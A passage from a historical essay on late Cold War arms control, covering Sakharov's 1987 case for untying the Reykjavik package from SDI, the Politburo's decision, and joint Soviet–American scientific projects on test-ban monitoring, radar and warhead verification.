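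This reasoning hardly applied to intermediate-range missiles, which could not reach the United States with or without a shield. They were in the package mainly as leverage, and the package held up talks on them too. In the U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, Reagan called the package a major step backward and complained that it centered on killing SDI. He also recalled that he and Gorbachev had promised in November 1985 to speed up work on an interim agreement on intermediate-range missiles.

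### Velikhov's forum and Sakharov's invitation

The forum met from 14 to 16 February 1987. More than 1,000 people from 80 countries attended, in eight groups that included doctors, retired generals, businesspeople and religious leaders. Von Hippel helped Velikhov organize the scientists' group, which had 250 participants. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) reported on 3 February that Velikhov had announced the invitations. One was for Sakharov, who had been back from exile for six weeks and wanted more details before deciding whether to attend.

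The forum may have helped bring Sakharov home. Von Hippel and colleagues write that planning for it put "overwhelming pressure" on the Politburo to release him in time. Velikhov told Spencer that he had also tried to persuade the Central Committee to bring Sakharov back. Sakharov knew the government would use his presence at the forum for propaganda, but he thought it was worth speaking in public after so many years of enforced silence.

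On 11 February von Hippel visited Sakharov's apartment with Jeremy Stone, the president of FAS. Stone suggested that Sakharov urge Gorbachev to ignore SDI and accept the missile cuts. Stone expected later presidents to abandon the program as too expensive, and he thought the United States would not break the ABM Treaty while cuts were under way. Sakharov replied that he had been thinking along the same lines. Stone wrote afterwards that Sakharov was nervous about his speeches and pleased to find that Stone's two-page paper resembled his own. On two later evenings Sakharov and Bonner thanked the Americans for supporting him on this point, so they had evidently worried that nobody would.

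### The "Maginot line in space"

Sakharov spoke at three sessions, on strategic missiles, SDI and nuclear testing, and considered the speech on SDI the most important. The text he later published in *Time* began with the reasons SDI would fail. Soviet and American specialists had been discussing most of these since 1983, including attacks on the space stations, shorter boost phases and decoys. He added that the Soviet Union might disable the stations before a war became nuclear, and that missiles fired from close range on low trajectories would mostly escape the defense. He called SDI a "Maginot line in space", after the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940.

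Sakharov rejected Velikhov's argument that even a poor shield could encourage a first strike. He answered that an American attack would not necessarily do much to weaken Soviet retaliation, and that SDI would still have nearly all its flaws against it. His answer avoided the tension in Velikhov's case, but he may have been too confident. A country that had just lost many of its missiles and command posts would find it harder to coordinate decoys, jamming and attacks on satellites.

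He then addressed what he called a seemingly serious argument for the package. Caspar Weinberger, the American defense secretary, had recently proposed deploying space stations early, each carrying several dozen interceptors. These could not stop the existing Soviet force, but they might stop a much smaller one. The Soviet Union might therefore be almost disarmed if it made deep cuts and the United States then deployed the stations.

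Sakharov thought the United States was very unlikely to deploy SDI after missile cuts began. He expected SDI to lose popularity once disarmament was under way, and prominent Americans were convinced that Congress would not allow deployment. If the United States deployed it anyway, the Soviet Union could stop the cuts, build mobile missiles and cruise missiles, and develop weapons against SDI's stations, concentrating on the few that found targets and directed the defense. All this would cost about as much as continuing the arms race under the package that tied missile cuts to SDI, and he wanted to replace the vulnerable missiles in silos in any case.

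He reached this conclusion by comparing the two policies. If the Soviet Union kept the package, he expected the arms race to continue and the United States to deploy SDI. If it dropped the package, he thought both countries would probably make the cuts, and the Soviet Union would at worst be no worse off than if it had kept it.

The comparison depends on two claims that Sakharov could not prove. He called the deployment of SDI under the package "inevitable", although Congress might have stopped it then too. He also assumed that the Soviet Union could rebuild its forces in time. That would take years, but so would putting the American stations into orbit. His forecast about American politics was good. Senator Sam Nunn, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, soon warned Reagan of deep cuts in SDI's budget if the administration reinterpreted the ABM Treaty to allow tests of a space-based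 defense, and the United States quietly gave up Reagan's program after he left office. The problem returned after 2002, when the United States withdrew from the treaty and began to deploy a smaller defense. By 2016 Russia was citing American missile defense as a main reason for refusing further strategic cuts.

In their conversations that week, Sakharov and Stone called their alternative "conditional" disarmament. Under the package, the Soviet Union would not begin cutting missiles until the Americans had agreed to limit SDI. Sakharov and Stone wanted the cuts to begin at once. Sakharov thought they should stop only if the United States deployed SDI, and Stone only if it violated a strict reading of the ABM Treaty.

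### Sakharov's other two speeches

In his speech on strategic missiles, Sakharov accepted the 50 percent cut discussed at Reykjavik as a natural start but did not think it the best one, because it would reduce all kinds of weapons in proportion. He wanted to begin, as he had told Drell in 1983, with the silo missiles that each country was most tempted to attack first. He also warned the West not to use the arms race to exhaust the Soviet Union. He said there was no chance that the country would collapse politically and economically, although it did collapse less than five years later.

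Sakharov's speech on testing was awkward for his hosts, because Velikhov and Gorbachev were campaigning for a complete test ban and he called the question minor. He argued that designers could make and maintain satisfactory nuclear weapons without new tests, so a ban would do little to slow the arms race. Von Hippel later pressed him about new kinds of weapons, such as X-ray lasers. Sakharov seemed to accept that limiting these was important and would require a test ban, and said his speech had not been about them.

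### Who opposed him and who heard him

Sakharov wrote that Velikhov and Andrei Kokoshin, Velikhov's deputy in the Committee of Soviet Scientists, "argued at length against some of my ideas". He did not say which ideas. Von Hippel recalls that some Soviet nuclear strategists heavily criticized Sakharov's proposal to drop the package, but does not name them. Velikhov and Kokoshin could also have objected to what Sakharov said about first strikes or the test ban.

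Kokoshin was exploring another way out of the deadlock. The day before the forum, he and von Hippel chaired a workshop on the ABM Treaty. John Pike of FAS suggested that the two governments stop arguing over words such as "laboratory" and "component" and agree on numerical limits, for example a maximum diameter for mirrors. The treaty already limited some radars by the product of their power and antenna area. Such a compromise might have satisfied the Soviet condition on SDI, so Gorbachev would not have had to drop the condition. Sakharov also hoped for a compromise on SDI, but he did not want missile cuts to wait for one.

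Few people outside the scientists' sessions learned what Sakharov had said, because the sessions were closed to reporters. According to Stone, the Western organizers had wanted this. *Pravda* reported that Sakharov considered the case for SDI unsound and the program an obstacle to negotiations, but it left out his case against the package. *Time* heard from his son-in-law about a week after the forum and published the speeches in March. By then the Politburo had acted, so Sakharov could not have influenced its decision through public opinion.

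Gorbachev heard the proposal on 16 February, when von Hippel summarized the scientists' conclusions, including Sakharov's recommendations, for him and a large audience in the Kremlin. Gorbachev gave no sign of a change in his own speech that day. He called for a ban on weapons in space, an old Soviet proposal, and when the response was weak he remarked that he had counted on more fervent applause. When Stone asked a high official why there was no new initiative, the official answered that some people thought it would be demeaning to make another after so many American rebuffs. On 19 February Sakharov was still telling Stone that someone should organize an international campaign to persuade the Soviet Union to put the package aside.

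### Yakovlev's memorandum and the Politburo meeting

Another group of Americans had argued against the package in Moscow at the beginning of the month. A delegation from the Council on Foreign Relations, which included the former secretaries of state Henry Kissinger and Cyrus Vance, met Gorbachev, Marshal Akhromeyev and Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest advisers. Akhromeyev told them that the Soviet Union was willing to move ahead, but only on the basis of the package. The delegation replied that this would make progress impossible and that the two countries should negotiate each subject separately. It also visited Sakharov on 5 February. In his memoirs he recalls Kissinger asking whether a reformed Soviet Union might become more dangerous, but does not mention any discussion of the package.

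On 25 February 1987 Yakovlev sent Gorbachev a long memorandum about the visit. The National Security Archive (2005) dated it to about December 1986, which must be wrong if the memorandum analyzes a visit in February. The National Security Archive (2019) gives the February date and calls the memorandum the most powerful single argument for separating missile cuts from SDI.

Yakovlev's reasons were almost entirely political. The right wing dominated the Reagan administration, he wrote, and the scandal over secret arms sales to Iran had weakened the president. If the Soviet Union wanted any agreement in Reagan's last two years, it needed a major new initiative to make Washington negotiate seriously. The Soviet Union was also about to end an 18-month pause in nuclear testing. The first explosion, on 26 February, would lower European opinion of Gorbachev's reforms, and a dramatic offer would help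 to restore it. Yakovlev did not base his case on Soviet security or on the weakness of SDI, and only implied that the concessions would do no harm.

The Politburo met on the day of the test. Andrei Gromyko, the former foreign minister, formally proposed untying the package, though the leaders had probably settled the matter beforehand. Gorbachev called the move the only way to restart the talks in Geneva, and Shevardnadze argued that the Soviet Union needed to regain European trust after the test. Both arguments closely followed Yakovlev's memorandum. Everyone who spoke was in favor, including the defense minister, Sergei Sokolov, who later criticized the treaty. On 28 February Gorbachev publicly offered a separate agreement on intermediate-range missiles in Europe.

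### What the decision left tied to SDI

Sakharov had asked the leaders to separate cuts in strategic missiles from SDI as well, and most of his speech was about these missiles. Gorbachev hoped to move quickly from an agreement on missiles in Europe to one on strategic weapons, but he still linked strategic cuts to SDI when Secretary of State George Shultz came to Moscow in April.

| | Offer at Reykjavik | Sakharov's advice | Soviet position after February 1987 | Result |
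|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-range missiles | Remove from Europe, if Reagan limited SDI | Cut without waiting for limits on SDI | Separate agreement | Treaty signed in December 1987 |
| Strategic weapons | Halve, if Reagan limited SDI | Cut without waiting, starting with silo missiles | Still tied to SDI | Soviet Union dropped the link in 1989; treaty signed in 1991 |
| SDI | Keep within the ABM Treaty for ten years | Reach a compromise later | Continue to seek limits, with more flexibility on laboratory testing | No new treaty limits |

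The treaty on intermediate-range missiles required further Soviet concessions. Shultz wanted it to cover shorter-range missiles, including the new Oka, which had a range of only 400 kilometers by Soviet figures. Gorbachev agreed, and the Soviet Union later destroyed 239 Okas, which angered many officers. In July he also gave up the intermediate-range missiles in Soviet Asia. He and Reagan signed the treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty, and the United States destroyed 846.

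The Soviet military had its own reason to support the treaty. American missiles in Europe could reach Soviet targets very quickly, so removing them made the Soviet Union safer whether or not SDI worked.

### Who persuaded Gorbachev

Gorbachev gave the forum part of the credit. In his book *Perestroika*, published later in 1987, he wrote that his discussions with its participants had made a great impression on him, and that he had then discussed the results with the Politburo, which decided to "untie the Reykjavik package". Von Hippel quotes this passage as evidence of the forum's influence. But Gorbachev was writing partly for foreign readers, whom he had reason to flatter, and he credited an "international intellectual elite" without naming Sakharov.

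sakharov.space's *The Return* goes further. It states that Gorbachev soon supported Sakharov's position, and that this made the treaty possible. Gorbachev had in fact accepted only the part about intermediate-range missiles.

Gorbachev also received a KGB transcript of parts of Sakharov's conversation with Stone and von Hippel. Someone underlined passages in it, but the ones von Hippel describes are about warhead design, the Soviet reliance on silos and a possible trip abroad. The Bukovsky Archive dates the KGB's cover note to 1 January 1987, almost six weeks before the conversation. This date is evidently wrong, so the note does not establish that Gorbachev had the transcript before the Politburo met.

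The accounts of Velikhov's part are harder to reconcile. Sakharov remembered him as an opponent. Von Hippel and his coauthors, including Velikhov's old friend Sagdeev, wrote a tribute to Velikhov in 2025, two months after his death. They said that Velikhov and Sagdeev had been making "the same arguments" to Gorbachev, and that Sakharov's public statement of them then helped to persuade the Politburo. "The same arguments" could mean that SDI would not work, which Velikhov had certainly told Gorbachev, or that the Soviet Union should drop the package.

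Velikhov's own account was more limited. He told Spencer in 1997 that he had discussed the link between SDI and intermediate-range missiles with Gorbachev, who at first had not wanted to make it. Velikhov thought that by making it, the Soviet side lost half a year and the chance of a strategic treaty while Reagan was in office. He added that at Reykjavik the Soviet side could have ignored SDI and quickly made an agreement on strategic missiles. When Spencer asked whether he had promoted that idea himself, he answered "No". He promised to explain why not, but moved on to Chelomei's orbiting interceptors without fully explaining.

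All of these accounts could be true. Velikhov may have favored a separate agreement on missiles in Europe without being ready to tell Gorbachev to set SDI aside in talks on strategic weapons. He could have privately advised Gorbachev to do roughly what the Politburo did in February and still argued at the forum against Sakharov, who wanted much more. Velikhov was also the forum's host and a senior official, and the package was still government policy that weekend, while Sakharov had no post to protect and could say what he thought.

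Yakovlev's reasons best explain the timing. They were the reasons Gorbachev and Shevardnadze gave in the Politburo, and they fit a decision limited to missiles in Europe, since Europeans would notice that offer most. If Sakharov's speech had been decisive, one would expect the Politburo to have separated strategic missiles from SDI too. The leaders would probably have made the same decision that month without him.

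Yakovlev could treat the concession as safe partly because of what scientists had already told Gorbachev. By 1987 Gorbachev was saying that the Soviet Union could counter SDI for a tenth of what the Americans would spend, and von Hippel credits Velikhov's group with convincing him of this. That advice, together with the countermeasure studies then under way, probably mattered more than anything said at the forum. Sakharov's speech added the support of a famous critic who had no reason to please the government, and showed Gorbachev that Western scientists, as well as Kissinger's delegation, would welcome a concession.

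The Soviet government took longer to follow the rest of Sakharov's advice. In October 1987 the two governments were still arguing about how many years each would promise to stay in the ABM Treaty, which held up the agreement on strategic weapons. Soviet negotiators stopped insisting on limits to SDI in 1989, the year Sakharov died. When the Soviet Union signed the strategic treaty in July 1991, it reserved the right to withdraw if the United States abandoned the ABM Treaty. This was close to the conditional disarmament that Sakharov had discussed with Stone in his apartment.

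## 1985 to 1989: American scientists at Soviet nuclear sites

Gorbachev made some arms control proposals without tying them to SDI. On 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, he stopped Soviet nuclear tests and said they would resume at the end of the year unless the United States stopped too. The Reagan administration refused because it wanted to develop new weapons. Its officials suggested that the Soviets had just finished a series of tests and could easily pause, and that they might be cheating with small explosions at their main test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. In *Citizen Scientist*, von Hippel and Kurokawa (2019) point out that cheating would have been difficult at the other Soviet site, on Novaya Zemlya, because seismic stations in Norway monitored it well.

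Gorbachev extended the moratorium through 1986, but it drew a much weaker public response than the 1958 moratorium. Von Hippel suggested in 1989 that this was because testing had moved underground, which ended the fallout that had frightened people. If so, the partial ban that Sakharov recommended in the early 1960s had made a complete ban harder to get.

Disagreement over inspections had kept underground tests out of the 1963 treaty, and American opponents of a ban still argued that nobody could verify one. A cheater might wait for an earthquake to cover a test, or muffle the shock by exploding the bomb in a huge cavern. Opponents claimed that a cavern could weaken the signal by a factor of 300. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) calls that figure exaggerated. Velikhov proposed to let foreigners install instruments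 close to the test site, which would make both tricks harder.

### The offer in Copenhagen

In October 1985 Velikhov spoke at a conference in Copenhagen for the centenary of the physicist Niels Bohr, who had argued that nuclear disarmament would require an open world. Velikhov suggested that scientists set up their own laboratory to detect nuclear explosions and pay for it with private donations. "We do not need anyone's permission to make it", he said. Von Hippel was jet-lagged and did not take in the idea until Velikhov repeated it on the bus back to the hotel.

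A Soviet scientist needed permission to bring foreigners near a nuclear test site. Velikhov told Spencer in 1997 that he had discussed the idea with Gorbachev and Marshal Akhromeyev before he went to Copenhagen. He first said that they had given him permission, then corrected himself and said it had come later.

Thomas Cochran had a similar idea. He was a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group that often sued the US government. In Cochran (2026), *Thomas B. Cochran Oral History*, he recalls that he first considered monitoring only the Nevada test site, but nobody would have paid for a project that seemed to favor the Soviet Union. Early in 1986 he drafted identical letters asking Reagan and Gorbachev to let private scientists put seismic stations around both countries' test sites. A young Soviet diplomat in Washington insisted that the letters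 also call on Reagan to join the moratorium, which Cochran thought ruined the idea. The Soviet Foreign Ministry would not accept his proposal, and he was ready to give up until Jeremy Stone of FAS advised him to try the Academy of Sciences.

In April von Hippel went to Moscow with Parliamentarians for Global Action, an international group of legislators, who urged Shevardnadze to continue the moratorium. The meeting consisted of tea, cookies and polite statements. Von Hippel then took the group to see Velikhov, who first asked whether they had any good ideas. By the end of the conversation the two physicists had agreed to hold a workshop in Moscow the next month.

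### An agreement between private bodies

Three groups brought proposals to the workshop in May 1986. The parliamentarians could monitor a moratorium only if the United States joined it. A seismologist from the US Geological Survey needed the Reagan administration's approval, which he would not have received. NRDC was free to act, and Cochran had brought its chairman, the New York lawyer Adrian DeWind, who could commit the organization immediately.

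Velikhov had just returned from Chernobyl, where he was advising on the reactor accident. He sent his visitors to Leningrad for a couple of days while he sought approval. When they came back, he told them to draft an agreement with his staff that afternoon, and he and DeWind signed it in the evening. Under the agreement, the Academy and NRDC would set up seismic stations around each country's main test site. DeWind briefed *The New York Times* the same night, and foundations soon provided at least $1 million.

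The Americans had no clear permission from their own government either. Before the trip, DeWind and Cochran briefed the State Department, and the deputy secretary, John Whitehead, sent DeWind a short letter asking him to keep American policy in mind. Whitehead neither endorsed the project nor told them to stay home, and they took this as permission to go.

Because the agreement was between an academy and an environmental group, the project could go ahead without the two governments agreeing on a test ban or even starting to negotiate one. The governments could still have stopped it by refusing visas and export licenses, but someone would have had to make that decision and defend it.

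### "They're already there"

The American team reached Moscow on 3 July with 20 tons of equipment. Velikhov was ill in a hospital, and officials said that the team could not go to the test site. Cochran and a Soviet academician, Vladimir Keilis-Borok, then drafted a memorandum, which Cochran and Velikhov signed. It stated that recording nuclear tests was "not necessary to the success of the joint research", even though the project was about verifying a test ban. This wording let officials admit the instruments without agreeing to let foreigners record a Soviet test, and there were no tests to record while the moratorium lasted. On 9 July American and Soviet seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan and set up temporary instruments about 180 kilometers from the test site.

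The Politburo discussed the project that month, after a tense session on Chernobyl. Velikhov thought that Anatoly Dobrynin, a Central Committee secretary and former ambassador to Washington, had promised his support, but Dobrynin and others wanted more study and the same access in the United States. The Defense Ministry objected that even 300 kilometers was too close to the site, and it talked of high treason.

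Velikhov gave two accounts of what happened next. He told von Hippel that when Gorbachev stayed behind after the meeting and suggested that they not go ahead, he replied, "Sorry, boss, they're already there." He told Spencer that he asked Gorbachev what to do, and Gorbachev told him to follow the discussion. The discussion had gone against the project, so a cautious official would have stopped it, but Velikhov decided that Gorbachev had given him "more or less freedom" and kept the Americans in Kazakhstan.

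The second version is more useful for understanding how Velikhov worked, though the first makes a better story. In both, Gorbachev did not order him to send the team home. An unclear answer suited Gorbachev, who did not have to overrule his colleagues and could have blamed Velikhov if the project had gone wrong. It also put Velikhov at considerable risk, and his deputy Andrei Kokoshin admired him for acting ahead of Gorbachev. But the method depended on a leader who privately wanted the result. Under Brezhnev or Chernenko, an adviser who treated a vague remark as permission to bring foreigners near a nuclear test site could have expected to lose his post.

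Velikhov also publicized the work at an international conference on the test ban, which he held in Moscow that July. The seismologists showed their first recordings there, which included earthquakes but no nuclear tests. Velikhov had von Hippel present the scientists' conclusions to Gorbachev, and *Pravda* put the meeting on its front page the next day. Von Hippel thinks this was aimed largely at the Politburo, where some members wanted to resume testing. He suspects that Velikhov chose him because "chairman of the Federation of American Scientists" sounded like the head of all American scientists, although the group had only a few thousand members.

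### What the seismometers measured

A seismometer records ground motion, even motion too slight for a person to feel. Earthquakes and underground explosions both send waves through rock, but with different mixtures of slow and rapid vibrations. Von Hippel used this difference in one of the transparencies he showed Gorbachev, to answer the argument that an earthquake could hide a test. On 14 September 1979, instruments in Norway had recorded a distant earthquake and a small Soviet test at almost the same time. The earthquake hid the test in vibrations of about one to three cycles per second, but it was weaker between about three and five, where the test stood out clearly. The test's yield was only about 500 tons, a few percent of the Hiroshima bomb's.

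Rapid vibrations die out faster than slow ones as they travel, so it helps to record them close to their source. The team in Kazakhstan chose seismometers that could record these vibrations, and later put permanent instruments in holes 100 meters deep, away from surface noise.

The stations also helped with a dispute over the size of Soviet tests. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. American analysts estimated the yield of Soviet tests from the strength of their seismic waves, partly by comparison with tests in Nevada. But the hard rock under Semipalatinsk carries waves well. Velikhov compared the ground in Nevada to a children's sandbox and said that waves weakened twice as fast there.

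Suppose that, because of the rock, a bomb in Kazakhstan produces twice as strong a signal at a distant station as the same bomb in Nevada. If the signal grows roughly in proportion to the yield, an analyst using the Nevada scale will mistake a legal 150-kiloton Soviet test for an illegal 300-kiloton one. Seismologists had been warning of this error for some time. The joint project set off chemical explosions of known size near the stations, in Kazakhstan in 1987 and in Nevada in 1988, and the results confirmed the difference in the rock.

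The Reagan administration preferred a method called CORRTEX, in which technicians run a cable down a hole close to the bomb and measure how fast the shock wave travels along it. This required foreigners at the test site. In 1988 the two governments tried it at both countries' test sites, in the Joint Verification Experiment. Velikhov considered the experiment a waste of millions of dollars, since seismometers could do the job from far away. That seems too harsh, because the experiment settled the quarrel over cheating, after which the Senate approved the 1974 treaty. It also introduced Soviet and American weapons designers who later worked together on securing nuclear material.

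### The Krasnoyarsk radar

Velikhov and NRDC next turned to a Soviet violation of the ABM Treaty. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country, facing outward, because a radar that covers the sky over its own territory can help guide interceptors. The Soviet Union was building a very large radar far inland, near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Pentagon said it was meant to manage a missile defense battle.

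In September 1987 Cochran was in the Soviet Union with three members of Congress, who had come to see the seismic stations. According to Peace Magazine, Velikhov telephoned him at about six one evening and told him to gather the group, because they were leaving for Siberia at midnight. At the radar site, their hosts reluctantly let them inside for a few minutes. The distance between a radar's receivers depends on its wavelength, and from that distance the visitors concluded that the wavelength was too long for battle management. The building also had no protection against a nearby nuclear explosion.

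A congressional aide told a reporter that the construction was shoddy. Velikhov complained to Cochran that it was as if he had invited a guest home and the guest had told the newspapers the bathroom was dirty (von Hippel and Kurokawa, *Citizen Scientist*, 2020).

The visit weakened the most alarming American charge but confirmed that the radar was in the wrong place. Velikhov wanted his government to admit that the radar was for early warning and argue that the violation was only formal. The Foreign Ministry kept saying it was for tracking satellites, and the defense industry suggested offering it to the world as a scientific instrument. In 1989 Shevardnadze acknowledged the violation, and the government began tearing the radar down. Velikhov called this "not very critical but it's not very good".

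### A mistake about warheads

Velikhov's liking for bold initiatives also led to an embarrassing failure. In 1987 Soviet negotiators wanted the strategic weapons treaty to cover ship-based nuclear cruise missiles, which could reach Moscow from the seas around Europe. The Americans answered that nobody could tell a nuclear cruise missile from an ordinary one without intrusive inspections. Valeri Barsukov, director of a geochemistry institute of the Academy, told Velikhov that he could detect warheads from kilometers away.

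As Sagdeev remembered the idea, neutrons from a warhead on a ship would turn some of the argon in the air into argon-41, a radioactive form with a half-life of about two hours, leaving a faint radioactive trail behind the ship. Sagdeev told Velikhov that they first had to calculate whether anyone could distinguish this trail from natural background radiation. Velikhov agreed, but he had already told Gorbachev, who publicly announced the breakthrough around the time of the Washington summit in December. Several senior scientists, including the director of the weapons laboratory at Chelyabinsk-70, signed a letter to Gorbachev explaining that the method would not work. Officials kept the letter from him and started a national program to demonstrate the technique.

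Velikhov had been right about SDI partly because commissions of skeptical experts had spent years studying the physics. This time he went straight to Gorbachev. That access made the error worse because nobody checked the claim before it became Soviet policy.

### Measuring a warhead in the Black Sea

Sagdeev and von Hippel set up a joint study of what detectors could do, and Cochran proposed to Velikhov that they test some on a real warhead. On 5 July 1989 the Soviet navy made the cruiser *Slava* available off Yalta, with one nuclear-armed cruise missile in a launch tube. The sailors opened the hatch so the visitors could see the tip of the missile.

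The Americans placed a detector on the tube, directly above the warhead, where it had to stay for tens of minutes. It measured the energies of the gamma rays, which differ between radioactive substances and so reveal what the warhead contains. Barsukov's device failed, but a Soviet team used a helicopter to detect neutrons from the plutonium while flying past 70 meters away. The designers of the helicopter system had already used it on American ships and had photographs of American sailors waving at them.

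Khariton, still in charge of weapons design at Arzamas-16, had protested that the gamma rays would reveal the warhead's design, but Gorbachev overruled him. Khariton's concern had some basis, because designers at the Livermore laboratory in California calculated the gamma rays that various designs would produce and found one that matched the measurements fairly well. Von Hippel, who was one of the guests, doubts that this harmed Soviet security, though he was not responsible for protecting the secrets, as Khariton was.

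The experiment showed that inspectors could find a nuclear missile in a launcher on deck, but not that they could find warheads deep inside a ship or behind shielding. The Americans still refused to include these missiles in the strategic treaty, and the two countries agreed only to deploy no more than 880 each and to exchange figures every year. When a Soviet negotiator said during the visit that Moscow would remove warheads from surface ships even without verification, Cochran took the message to General Colin Powell, who rejected it. In 1991 the two governments agreed to remove warheads from their surface ships on nearly the same terms.

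### The lasers at Sary Shagan

After the Black Sea, Velikhov took the group to Ozersk, a closed city in the Urals that no foreigner had visited. He wanted to show that the Soviet Union was closing the reactors that made plutonium for its bombs. They flew on the defense minister's airplane. When von Hippel asked how Velikhov had arranged this, Velikhov said that he sat on a parliamentary committee that had to confirm the minister.

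They continued to Sary Shagan, the missile defense test site in Kazakhstan. A 1985 Pentagon booklet had included a painting of a building there firing a beam into space, and stated that the site's lasers might already be able to attack satellites. The visitors followed the beam lines back to the lasers. One line had 19 ruby lasers with a combined power of about 100 watts. The other had a 20-kilowatt carbon dioxide laser of the kind factories use for cutting and welding. The staff said they had tracked an aircraft but had never detected a reflection from a satellite, even one fitted with a special reflector. An American laser expert exclaimed "Toys!" when he saw the photographs. The US Army was testing a laser 50 times as powerful as the carbon dioxide laser.

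The visit refuted the Pentagon's claim about this building, but the Americans learned less about the Soviet laser program as a whole. Velikhov did not show his guests the one-megawatt gas laser that Soviet engineers had tested on an aircraft for the Skif project. He chose sites where the truth was better than American officials had claimed, or at least no worse.

### Complaints that the openness was one-sided

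Soviet critics could fairly say that their country was giving more than it got. The United States continued nuclear testing during this period, and American seismologists worked in Kazakhstan for two years before Soviet ones could go to Nevada. Richard Perle, a senior Pentagon official, demanded that the Soviet scientists first visit the Los Alamos weapons laboratory for a presentation on CORRTEX. Velikhov complained to Charles Wick, the head of the US Information Agency, that Reagan believed in private initiative but was blocking it in this case. Wick suggested that Velikhov write to Reagan and delivered the letter, which Velikhov credited for the permission that followed.

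When the Politburo discussed the seismic project, Velikhov had a good answer to the demand for symmetry. The project was meant to work against the Reagan administration, so it made no sense to wait for the administration's cooperation. He thought his critics saw the United States as a single opponent, while he was trying to help Americans in Congress and outside the government who already wanted a test ban. The Soviet Union could also surprise people by granting access, because it had kept so much closed to outsiders.

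This hurt him politically at home. In 1989 Gorbachev asked him to chair the new parliament's committee on the armed forces, and he agreed. When the appointment didn't come, Sagdeev asked their friend Yevgeny Primakov why, and Primakov said the defense industry wanted its own man in the post.

### Congress and the test ban

The seismic project had an effect in Washington within weeks. On 8 August 1986 Representative Edward Markey held up the first seismogram from Kazakhstan before the House of Representatives. The House then voted for a one-year halt to American tests above one kiloton, provided that the Soviet Union continued its own halt. Cochran recalled that a briefing on the project had won over several moderate Democrats. Von Hippel judged in 1989 that the project had probably had more political impact than the moratorium, because it proved that Moscow would accept monitoring on Soviet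 territory.

The Senate did not follow for six years, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. Seismometers had little to do with the changes that came in between. Von Hippel (2019) explains in *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* that an underground test at Semipalatinsk leaked radioactive gas in February 1989, and that protests in Kazakhstan forced the government to close the site. The Soviet Union tested only once more, on Novaya Zemlya in October 1990. A year later Gorbachev announced another moratorium, which Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, continued after the Soviet Union broke up.

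In the autumn of 1992, Congress passed a law that suspended American tests for nine months, allowed up to 15 more for safety and reliability, and ended them after September 1996 if other countries had also stopped. President George H. W. Bush signed it very reluctantly. By then Moscow had stopped testing and was a much weaker rival, which gave the law's supporters a stronger argument than anything in the seismic data. But the House vote of 1986 had revived a cause that Congress had neglected since 1963, and the seismic project deserves some credit for that.

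In 1993 the American laboratories asked for all 15 tests. Hazel O'Leary, the energy secretary, called in outside experts, including von Hippel and Sidney Drell, the physicist to whom Sakharov had written in 1983. Von Hippel doubted that the tests had a technical purpose. Drell thought they were politically necessary to win the laboratories' support for a treaty. Von Hippel recalled that one laboratory director then said, in effect, that the laboratories could manage without tests if they received as much money for not testing. President Clinton sided with O'Leary, and the laboratories got a large program of computing and experiments, much like the one Sakharov had proposed to Kurchatov in 1958.

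The halt in American and Russian testing made it possible to finish the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear tests and opened for signature in September 1996. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, partly because opponents still doubted that anyone could verify it. The treaty is not in force because nine of the countries that must ratify it, including the United States, have not. Still, only North Korea has openly tested since 1998. Late in 2025, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), President Trump seemed determined to resume testing, while the energy secretary said that no nuclear explosions were planned "at this time". Trump's administrations have also accused Russia and China of small secret tests, much as Reagan's officials accused the Soviet Union in 1985. Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran write that the administrations have produced no evidence against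 Russia and only ambiguous seismic evidence against China.

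## 1989 to the present: explanations of why some scientists were heard

In 1986 Velikhov got American seismologists into Kazakhstan less than two months after signing an agreement with a private group. Political scientists had not expected such openness from a closed dictatorship. In the 1970s, those who studied contacts across borders assumed that private groups were most likely to succeed in democracies, and on subjects other than security. *Transnational relations, domestic structures, and security policy in the USSR and Russia* (1995), a chapter by the American political scientist Matthew Evangelista, tries to explain why the Soviet Union was an exception.

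Evangelista argues that the leaders of a centralized state are hard to reach, but the state acts quickly once its top leader is persuaded. Only a handful of men could change policy on nuclear tests, and few scientists met them. But if the General Secretary liked an idea, other officials had little power to block it. In *The paradox of state strength*, Evangelista (1995) added that after 1989, when power was less concentrated, scientists were freer to promote their ideas but less able to get them adopted.

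Party files from 1960 show how limited scientists' access to policymakers was. On 5 January, Joseph Rotblat of Pugwash wrote to the Soviet Academy to propose a meeting in Geneva where scientists might settle technical disagreements in the test ban talks. According to *The paradox of state strength*, the Academy's president then had to ask the Central Committee for permission to send a delegation, and its Secretariat considered the request on 23 February. Others gained access through personal connections. Bernard Lown, an American cardiologist, called for a unilateral halt to testing in June 1984, more than a year before Gorbachev announced one. His partner in the antinuclear physicians' movement, Yevgeny Chazov, was the Soviet leaders' doctor.

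Scientists could gain access to the American government more easily than to the Soviet one, but they had more difficulty influencing its policy. Although most senior officials in Washington disliked the seismic project, middle-ranking officials handled the paperwork under their usual rules. Export licenses for sensitive equipment went through fairly smoothly, while visas, which should have been routine, caused trouble.

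Evangelista knew of only one other explanation for the new Soviet openness. Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, thought Moscow had decided it would learn more from inspections than the United States would. But the Soviet side got no American site to inspect in return for the visits to the Krasnoyarsk radar and the lasers at Sary Shagan, so Nitze's explanation does not account for those visits.

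The theory explains speed better than it explains why a leader agrees. Khrushchev heard Sakharov out in 1961 and rejected his advice, and Velikhov's access to Gorbachev did not prevent the July 1985 decision on missile defense research. Evangelista argues that scientists also need a "window", such as a new leader or a failed policy. But after a success, one can usually find a window in hindsight. In his book, he tried to address this by comparing issues on which such groups were active with issues on which they were not, and periods with and without a window. He also included cases in which Soviet policy did not become more moderate.

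### Testing and missile defense after 1989

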